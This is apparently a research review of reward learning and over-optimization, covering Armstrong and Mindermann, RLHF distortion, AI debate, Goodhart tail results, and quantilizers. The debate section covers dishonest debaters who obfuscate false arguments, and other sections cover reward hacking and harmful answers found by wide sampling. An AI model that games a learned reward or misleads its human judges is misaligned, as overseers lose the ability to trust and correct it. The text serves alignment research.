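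Their guarantee for greedy search requires the learned value to be within a fraction β of the true value for every set that greedy evaluates when it runs on the learned function. When greedy chooses 10 out of 1,000 elements, it evaluates 9,955 sets, while there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten. If the true function is submodular and never decreases when elements are added, and β is 1%, the ten elements greedy chooses are worth at least 59% as much as the best ten. With exact values, the guarantee would be 65%.

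The accuracy still has to improve as plans get larger. With β at 1%, the guarantee falls to 31% for choosing 100 elements and 5% for choosing 1,000, because the errors can lead the greedy algorithm to a worse choice at every step. This matches Horel and Singer's finding that greedy needs errors well below 1/k.

Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for local search, which adds or removes one element at a time. For convex functions, they consider gradient descent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that decreases the learned function fastest. This method needs the learned function's slopes to be accurate, rather than its values. If the slope error is at most ζ at every point the method visits, and no two points in the search space are more than D apart, then after enough steps the errors add at most about ζD to the final loss.

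This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, because the condition sometimes cannot be met. On the hard coverage functions, the greedy algorithm would have to evaluate sets with many sites from one group and few masking sites, and the samples contain no information about which of those sets are valuable.

The path also depends on the learned function, so correcting an error on the path may send the optimizer along a different one, where nobody has checked the accuracy. Qian and colleagues therefore train their practical method on artificial paths they construct from existing data. The method had the best average rank among 25 methods on five standard design tasks, but they call its connection to their theorems "motivational rather than a formal implication".

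### What this would require of human feedback

To make a learned reward accurate along the optimizer's path, people would have to judge the kinds of plan the optimizer considers, including unfinished ones and ones it later rejects. A fixed dataset of ordinary behaviour would not be enough. Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, partly addresses this. But each round of feedback covers the path the system has just taken, and the next update can lead it somewhere new.

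The greedy search that chooses 10 out of 1,000 elements would need 9,955 scores if people could score any set exactly. At one minute per score, this would take about 166 hours. If scores between 0 and 1 varied widely from person to person, a standard bound suggests averaging about 64,000 scores per set, or about 640 million in total, to get every average within 0.01 of the true mean with 95% confidence. Even that would be less accurate than the theorem requires for sets with low values. A reward model can reduce the number of scores needed by generalizing between similar sets, but this requires assumptions about what makes sets similar.

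More informative feedback could help too. Qian and colleagues describe work by Chen and others in which each sample of a coverage function lists the items the set covers instead of only counting them. Under some assumptions about how the samples are drawn, an algorithm can then guarantee a constant fraction of the best value. The equivalent in value learning would be to ask people which features of a plan they value, as well as how much they like the whole plan.

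Developers could also give the optimizer an easier task. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider a system that only has to find a nearly best plan among candidates sampled from a distribution, instead of among all possible plans. They prove that this is possible for exactly those families of functions that a learner can predict well on most inputs. Such a system can rely on a reward that predicts well, but it will miss any plan much better than its sampled candidates.

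## How much must people reveal about their values?

The limits on optimization from samples come from missing information, which a few well-chosen questions could often supply. But people's choices can also fail to reveal some facts about their values, no matter how many more choices of the same kind we observe. Unlike NP-hardness, this problem would remain even with unlimited computing time. If several very different reward functions fit the data equally well, a computer could list them all, but the data would give no reason to pick one.

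### The same behaviour under opposite rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by two unknowns, the reward function and the planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including every bias and mistake. A system that observes the person sees only the actions.

Suppose someone orders tea rather than coffee in every café. They may get more reward from tea and choose rationally, or they may get more reward from coffee and always choose the option with the lowest reward. Both explanations predict the same orders. A system that adopted the wrong one would bring them coffee, and would pursue whatever they liked least in the rest of their life too. Unlike Tomasik's reversed sign, which resulted from an error, the reversed reward function here fits the data perfectly.

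If a planner and a reward function together reproduce a person's behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward function. Every reward function fits the behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help. Asking the person does not help either, because the answer is another action that every reward function can fit. Without any assumption about the planner, whatever the system does, it has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that fits.

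Other ambiguities in reward learning are less serious. For example, the reward scale's zero point and unit do not affect which plan is best. If a person always chooses optimally, a system can narrow down their reward function by watching them in enough different environments.

### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the rational tea drinker and the perverse coffee lover are about equally simple.

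Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Under this reward function nobody makes mistakes, so a person who trips on the stairs wanted to trip. In another, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Both are simple because they contain almost nothing beyond a description of the behaviour, which any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must include.

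A realistic explanation has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain, for example, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic explanation to be longer than the absurd ones, but their arguments for this are informal and they call it a conjecture. Their simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol.

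### Assumptions that restore inference

To learn a reward function, a system needs assumptions about people's rewards or planning that observation alone cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people tend to choose the plan with the higher reward. A model in which they tend to choose the lower one would give exactly the same choice probabilities if every reward were reversed. Ruling out the reversed reward function takes just one bit of information, but the developer has to supply it.

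Correcting for biases takes more than one bit of information. Suppose someone stays up late on eight nights out of ten. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives staying up a reward ln 4, or 1.39, higher than going to bed early, and more nights like these only make the estimate more certain. But temptation may add a bias b in favour of staying up, in which case the data determine only the sum of b and the true difference in reward. If b is 2, the true difference is −0.61, and going to bed early would be better for the person.

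A developer could ask the person at noon, when the temptation is weaker. If the person chooses an early night seven times out of ten, a developer who assumes these choices are unbiased would infer that the true difference is −0.85 and b is 2.23. But the person might choose an early night at noon to seem disciplined, in which case the evening choices would be the better guide. The developer cannot tell from the choices alone which assumption is right.

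Researchers have tried other assumptions. Some infer a person's preferences together with a few specific biases, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead. Others learn how people plan from tasks where the reward is already known, or start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit. Each approach can work if its assumption is roughly true, and Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair.

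### When comparisons hide how much people care

Even if everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, pooled comparisons may not reveal which plan is best for the group. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each person assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1. People choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each difference in utility multiplied by β, so a higher β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

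Suppose a town has to choose one of many projects. One is a dialysis clinic, and the others are things like murals and fountains. Let β be 4.6, so that people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99% of comparisons.

| Group | Share of town | Value of clinic | Value of any other project | Chance of choosing the clinic over another project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
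| Other residents | 80% | 0 | 0.109 | 37.75% |
| Whole town | 100% | 0.200 | 0.087 | 50% |

The clinic wins exactly half of its comparisons. So does every other project, because nobody has a preference between any two of the other projects. If each resident answers only one question, the answers look like coin tosses, and even infinitely many of them are not enough to identify the clinic. A method must therefore guess, and it will usually pick a project with less than half the clinic's average value.

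This happens because the probability of choosing an option levels off as the difference in utility grows. The patients care roughly nine times as much as the other residents, but their answers are only four times as far from 50%.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. For a β of 4.6 it is 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is about 43% of the best average utility. If people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.9% of comparisons, the limit rises to 3.46. More consistent answers make the problem worse, because occasional mistakes are what reveal that a preference is weak.

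Distortion is a ratio, so, like the approximation ratios discussed earlier, it depends on where the zero of the scale is. In the town, a distortion of 2.3 corresponds to a loss of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using average utility also means assuming that one person's 1 is worth as much as another's, which no comparison can confirm.

### Nash learning and reward-based training

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other mixture the developer allows, and it does so without fitting a reward function.

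In the proof, let x be the average utility of the Nash mixture and y that of the best mixture. When β is 4.6, the Nash mixture's chance of beating the best mixture in a comparison is at most 1/2 + 1.149x − 0.49y. This chance is at least 1/2, so 0.49y is at most 1.149x, and y is at most 2.34 times x.

Standard RLHF, which fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons, does worse. If there is no limit on how far the system can move from its original behaviour, the distortion is at least about β and at most about β²/4 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that with the usual limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

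An example adapted from their proof has three responses, again with a β of 4.6. For 96% of people, response C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth 0. For the other 4%, B is worth 1 and both A and C are worth 0. The average utility is 0.21 for A and 0.04 for B. However, C loses to B in 4.9% of their comparisons and to A in only 4.6%. If C appears in the data 200 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C largely determine the fitted rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A.

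This would do no harm if the system could choose C. But suppose that C is an expert's answer that the language model almost never produces, and that the developer's limit stops the system from producing it much more often. The system then has to choose between A and B. A wins 70% of their direct comparisons, so Nash learning would favour A, but RLHF pushes the system towards B.

The exponential loss requires the data to contain many responses that the system rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the original system produces the compared responses. If developers choose the pairs in a correlated way, so that some pairings are much more common than others, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for any β.

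Asking each person more questions can reveal how much they care. If every resident compares the clinic with ten other projects, and their answers vary independently, about 18% of the town will choose the clinic all ten times. If they chose by coin toss, only 0.1% would. But someone who mildly prefers murals may choose them every time, just as someone who cares a great deal would. The same lower bound therefore still applies to a wide class of methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, when each person answers several questions.

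### The cost of agreeing on every task

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must tell each other to reach agreement. N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree on M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world and a function f that gives each state a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and prior beliefs about the state. They exchange messages until, on every task, each pair of agents' expected scores are within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

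The main theorem is that for some tasks and prior beliefs, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits of communication. This holds for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves the bound with tasks that have nothing in common, so that agreement on one is no help with the next, and counts the cost for every pair of agents.

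The number of states, D, matters when agents start from different prior beliefs. For one class of protocols, in which agents first establish a common prior and no single bit changes their beliefs too much, the bound becomes M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that agents who already share a prior avoid the dependence on D.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that developers should aim for a small set of values that people can agree on. The theorem supports this conclusion only if the number of separate tasks is astronomical. With 1,000 tasks, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 660,000 bits if the unspecified constant is 1. That is about 83 kilobytes, which is smaller than a typical photograph. If every state needs its own task, the number of bits grows exponentially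 with the number of features that describe the state. With 300 yes-or-no features, there are more than 10⁹⁰ tasks.

The factor N² also seems larger than value learning needs, because an AI system can learn what people want without making them agree with each other. With 1,000 people and one AI system, there are 500,500 pairs of agents, but only 1,000 of those pairs include the AI.

Shared structure further reduces the number of bits needed, as it did for Marklund and colleagues' bound on the bits a safe reward must contain. If a person's scores on 1,000 tasks are all determined by 20 known features, each with a ten-bit weight, 200 bits are enough, while sending each score separately to within 0.01 takes about 6,600. A system can also get some of the bits before anyone gives feedback. Language models learn from trillions of words of text, much of it about what people want, but using that text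 still requires an assumption about how people's words relate to their values.

Agreement is also a different goal from learning values correctly. Agents can agree on a wrong answer, for example if an AI system persuades people to share its mistaken expectations. In addition, all the agents in Nayebi's model use the same f for a task and disagree only about the state of the world, so the model can represent a disagreement about values only if the state includes facts about what people want.

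### Rare states and reward hacking

Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the number of states is large. This rests mainly on a result about agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. If two agents' priors differ by ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples to detect the difference. Nayebi constructs a case where ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states. With 100 states, the agents would need around 10⁴³ samples.

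But two priors that differ by so little also give almost the same expected score. The samples are needed to detect the disagreement, not to bring the expected scores within 0.01 of each other. A rare state becomes dangerous when an optimizer selects for it, as in the million-plan example, and the proof does not include an optimizer. The proof shows that random sampling misses rare states, which is a reason to ask about dangerous ones directly. Nayebi likewise recommends that developers concentrate oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

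For two agents with a common prior and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's formula gives more calls to the agents' basic operations than there are atoms in the universe. That number is an upper bound for a protocol in which the agents imitate ideal reasoners, so it does not show that every protocol is that slow.

### Choosing the questions

Interaction can greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose a system must find out how many extra minutes, up to 100, a person would accept for a safer route. A fixed list of yes-or-no questions needs 99 entries to find the answer to within a minute. If each question instead halves the remaining range, seven are enough.

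Seven questions is also the minimum, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and seven is the smallest number of bits that can distinguish 100 possibilities. Good questions therefore reduce the answers needed to the amount of information that is missing, but no further. They also cannot separate two explanations that predict the same answer to every question, like the two accounts of the tea drinker.

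### Letting a judge read part of an argument

Some questions take a lot of work to answer because a person would first have to study a long plan. Proof checking can help here. It led to hardness results in the PCP theorem, but checking long arguments with little work is also useful in itself.

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one of these to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough to judge. If each claim splits into ten and the debate goes six levels deep, the full argument has a million final steps, but the judge sees only 60 claims and decides only the last one. Debate relies on an opponent to find errors, whereas the PCP format makes them easy to find by spreading them throughout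 the proof.

The weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so obscure that neither side knows which one is wrong. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments on debate. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided it in a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which in this example means all million steps.

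*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short, branching form. A prover breaks the claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a part to debate further and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, one of them is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives every step a probability of 99%. The prover cannot gain by calling these probabilities too low, because on average they are exactly right. But they are not high enough to support the conclusion, so the false argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this in general, using little more computation than the prover.

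The same tactic can defeat a correct argument. If all 100 steps are true, the prover can show only that one of the estimates is 1% too low, which is too little to matter. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An argument that needs only 60 of its 100 steps is stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that more than 40 are false is at most 1 in 41, however the errors are related. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and corrected the error.

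This requirement could be a problem for safety questions. A plan with 1,000 steps may be safe only if every step is safe, and the obvious argument that the plan is safe is unstable. The protocol would then reject a safe plan unless the prover found a more redundant argument. Rejecting safe plans is better than accepting dangerous ones, but it limits how useful the system can be.

Debate reduces the work of judging a complicated plan, but it doesn't reduce the number of plans that people have to judge. The theorems also treat human judgment as the standard of correctness. If people consistently mistake confident answers for honest ones, every debate that ends by asking them whether an answer is honest will repeat the mistake.

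## What happens to small errors as optimization gets stronger?

A learned reward will contain errors no matter how much people reveal about their values. A system that searches for the highest learned reward tends to find plans whose learned reward is too high, and a wider search makes this more likely.

### The optimizer's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

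The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If they are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave much smaller disappointments (0.22 and 0.05) because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Disappointment differs from regret. When all three options are worth 0, the choice makes no difference, no matter how misleading the estimate is. If their values are instead spaced 1 apart, 27% of choices are wrong, and each wrong choice loses at least 1.

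The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler corrected for this effect with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind. If true values and errors both follow bell curves centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, half of any score is error on average, so the correction halves every score. This removes the expected disappointment but leaves the ranking, and therefore the choice, unchanged.

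The correction changes the choice only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose option A scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, while option B scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The corrected scores are 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B.

### Searching through more answers

In best-of-N selection, the system returns the highest-scoring of N drafts. Suppose the quality of the drafts and the errors in the learned reward are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts has an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. For the highest-scoring of a million, the averages are 6.88 and 3.44. The quality and the score's overestimate of it both nearly double, so the optimizer's curse does not by itself make more searching harmful.

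A rare, severe error, like the one in the million-plan example, is different. Suppose one draft in a million is harmful but scores higher than any harmless one. A search that picks the highest-scoring of N drafts will choose a harmful one whenever the N drafts include one, which has probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ. This is about 1% for 10,000 drafts, 63% for a million and 95% for three million.

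*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions respond harmfully to many queries if someone samples enough answers, even without a prompt designed to get around their safeguards. Ordinary sampling is too slow to measure such small probabilities, so the researchers drew answers from a second model that produces harmful ones more often. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. If the second model is 10,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one ten-thousandth.

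These measurements show that a wide search can find harmful answers, but not that a reward model would score them highly. A good reward model might rank them last, in which case a wider search would make the system safer.

### Why the tails of the error distribution matter

The outcome of a very wide search depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. A bell curve is light-tailed because this chance falls faster than any exponential.

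Suppose the true values of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learned reward adds an independent error of at least 0.01 to each. The chance that the error exceeds x is (0.01/x)³, so one error in a thousand exceeds 0.1 and one in a million exceeds 1. The correlation between learned reward and true value is above 0.999. A system sets a minimum learned reward and picks at random among the plans that reach it.

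| Minimum score | Share of plans that reach it | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 in 200 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560,000 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 0.52 |

Moderate selection works very well here, but extreme selection does little better than picking a plan at random, which gives 0.5. To score 11, a perfect plan needs an error of 10 and a worthless plan needs an error of 11. An error of 10 is only 1.3 times as likely as an error of 11, so a score of 11 is almost no evidence that a plan is good.

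If the errors instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average (0.015), the average true value would level off at 0.985. With bell-curve errors it would keep rising towards 1.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of these results. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and that the system accepts only plans whose learned reward is above a threshold:

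- If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and there is no upper limit on true value, the average true value of the accepted plans grows without limit as the threshold rises.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to that of an unselected plan.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, not that it makes things worse.

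*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) compares the tails of errors and true values. When both follow power laws and the true values have the heavier tail, the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring options approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, so options with extremely high scores are usually extremely good. When the errors have the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative.

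They also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the learned and true rewards have correlation ρ, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That threshold is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious for bell-curve errors. By their approximation for that case, a correlation of 0.99 stays useful until the system selects about one option in 50 billion.

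### When errors depend on true value

The theorem that more optimization keeps helping requires the errors to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the improvement stops even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. True values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 for plans worth between −1 and 1, and the learned reward is exact for all other plans.

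About one plan in 800 scores above 6. These plans have an average true value of about 0.4, because nearly all of them are mediocre plans with a large error. Only one plan in a billion is truly worth 6 or more. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value approaches 0 as the threshold rises. More optimization would stop helping in that case, and it also stops helping at the correct limit, which is 1 because the best of the mediocre plans need the smallest errors to reach a high score.

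Stronger optimization can make outcomes much worse if the worst plans have the heaviest error tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the true value of the selected plans falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how quickly its suggestions change a user's tastes. Across the 100,000 settings they tried, the correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction was 0.8. The setting with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best setting achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how an error can depend on what the system does, because the mistake about tastes matters most for the settings that exploit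 it.

### Why a penalty on distance may not help

The usual penalty for moving away from the base policy, a system's original behaviour, is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses the system now gives.

With a heavy-tailed reward, a system can gain a lot of learned reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Suppose the chance that a response of the base policy scores above t is 1/t³, and the system keeps its old behaviour 99% of the time but otherwise gives a response that scores above 1,000. This raises its average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15. It could gain as much by scoring above a million once in 100,000 responses, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the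 average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average. If the extreme scores are errors, the true reward barely changes, because the system behaves almost exactly as before. But Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and they note that training may not find them.

Capping the reward prevents the problem, though a cap can distort the goal when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

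Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences and the larger model's scores for 16,000 sequences from a chatbot both looked roughly like bell curves. The researchers then searched for sequences that the larger model scored highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

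This suggests that these models have light-tailed errors, but samples of this size provide little evidence about errors that occur once in a million responses. The direct search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light tails guarantee improvement only if the errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are, because other researchers have seen quality fall under optimization.

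### Measuring over-optimization

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Instead of asking people for judgments, they used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true reward. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against the imitations, and measured the gold score as the KL divergence grew. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score was close to

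d · (α − β · ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the size of the learned reward model and the amount of data behind it. Whatever their values, as long as both are positive, the curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the learned score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. The penalty could therefore help the gold score only by stopping the system at a lower KL divergence.

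*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so over-optimization does not require a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier studies often took the learned reward as given and did not examine how far a given set of preference data allows a system to move from its base policy.

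Huang and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they did not need a gold model. For each question, one of four reward models picked the answer it scored highest out of 8,192 written by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | School maths | Advanced maths |
|---|---|---|---|
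| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +21.7 |

Using the weakest reward model to choose among 8,192 drafts made the school maths answers worse than no selection. The larger reward models still gave large improvements, although the largest was not the best on advanced maths. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) likewise found that better reward models improved the results of alignment training, but warned that over-optimization limits the benefit. A maths answer is either right or wrong, so these experiments cannot show how much harm a very bad answer would do.

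Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the regret of best-of-N. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

C/N + √(N · ε²),

where C is the coverage number, which is larger when good responses are rarer, and ε² is the average squared error. More drafts make it likelier that a good response is among them, which reduces C/N, but they also make it likelier that a badly overrated one is.

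Suppose C is 10 and ε² is one in a million, as it would be if the learned reward overrated one response in a million by 1 and were exact on the rest. The bound is 0.11 at 100 drafts, falls to 0.04 at about 740, and rises back to 0.10 at 10,000. At a million drafts, the bound reaches 1, the whole scale, and there is a 63% chance that the drafts include the overrated response.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the search in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would ordinarily take, and picks at random from the top fraction q by learned reward. This limits the expected harm:

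1. Rank the actions by learned reward, and keep the highest-ranked ones that together have probability q under the base distribution.
2. To pick among them at random, divide their base probabilities by q and set all other probabilities to zero. No action is now more than 1/q times as likely as before.
3. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its harm. If harm is never negative, no term grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so neither does the total.

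If one ordinary action in a million is harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a harmful one in each decision. This holds even if the learned reward ranks every harmful action at the top, and the developer does not need to know which actions are harmful.

Best-of-N also limits harm, because it can pick a harmful answer only if one is among the N drafts. The chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single draft, so best-of-100 has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If quality follows a bell curve and the learned reward is exact, the quantilizer's answers are slightly better on average, at 2.67 standard deviations above the mean compared with 2.51 for best-of-100.

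Under the same assumptions about quality, the table shows how much performance each limit on harm costs when one ordinary action in a million is harmful. (One harmful action in a million hardly affects the average quality.)

| Fraction q | Average quality | Highest possible chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
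| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | No limit |

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on harmful actions being rare in the base distribution. If people take a harmful action once in 100 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might take one every time. *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption by arguing that people may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is less convincing for harms that people often cause without noticing.

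Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee because small risks add up, and the problem is worse when harm comes from a sequence of actions. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without the selection. It could instead pick a whole sequence from the top tenth of all sequences, but then it benefits from only one selection instead of ten.

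Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a learned reward that omits benefits as well as harms. Suppose 99% of ordinary actions have an omitted benefit of 1, and the other 1% have an omitted harm of 99. These average to zero, so ordinary behaviour seems fine. But if the harmful 1% score highest on the learned reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks only those. Carey proves that if the omitted benefits and harms can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

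Carey also tested quantilizers on a car that has to climb out of a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game. People demonstrated each task, and the quantilizers imitated the demonstrations that scored best on a flawed reward. The robot's flawed reward measured how far it leaned forward, and a system that fully optimized this reward leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers outperformed full optimization on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory gives a guarantee only for the pinball game. Imitation errors may explain the difference, because a system that learns from a few hundred games only approximates the behaviour that the theorem assumes.

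### Penalizing unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the system's new behaviour, minus 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² is much more sensitive to responses that used to be rare. If a system starts giving a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, χ² rises to about 100, while the KL divergence stays below 0.1.

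Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.9 and optimization raises the learned reward by 2. If χ² is 9, the true reward rises by at least 0.77. If χ² is 25, the expression is negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. To use the bound, a developer needs to estimate r, but only for the base policy's behaviour, which people can sample and judge before the system is optimized.

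In systems that act over many steps, the penalty also has to cover the situations the system reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin controller whose learned reward puts too much weight on saving money. Giving slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the base policy, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In this task, penalizing changes in the resulting situations improved on the base policy, but penalizing changes in actions did not.

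The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. "Best penalty" is the best result among the penalty types and strengths tested.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
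| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

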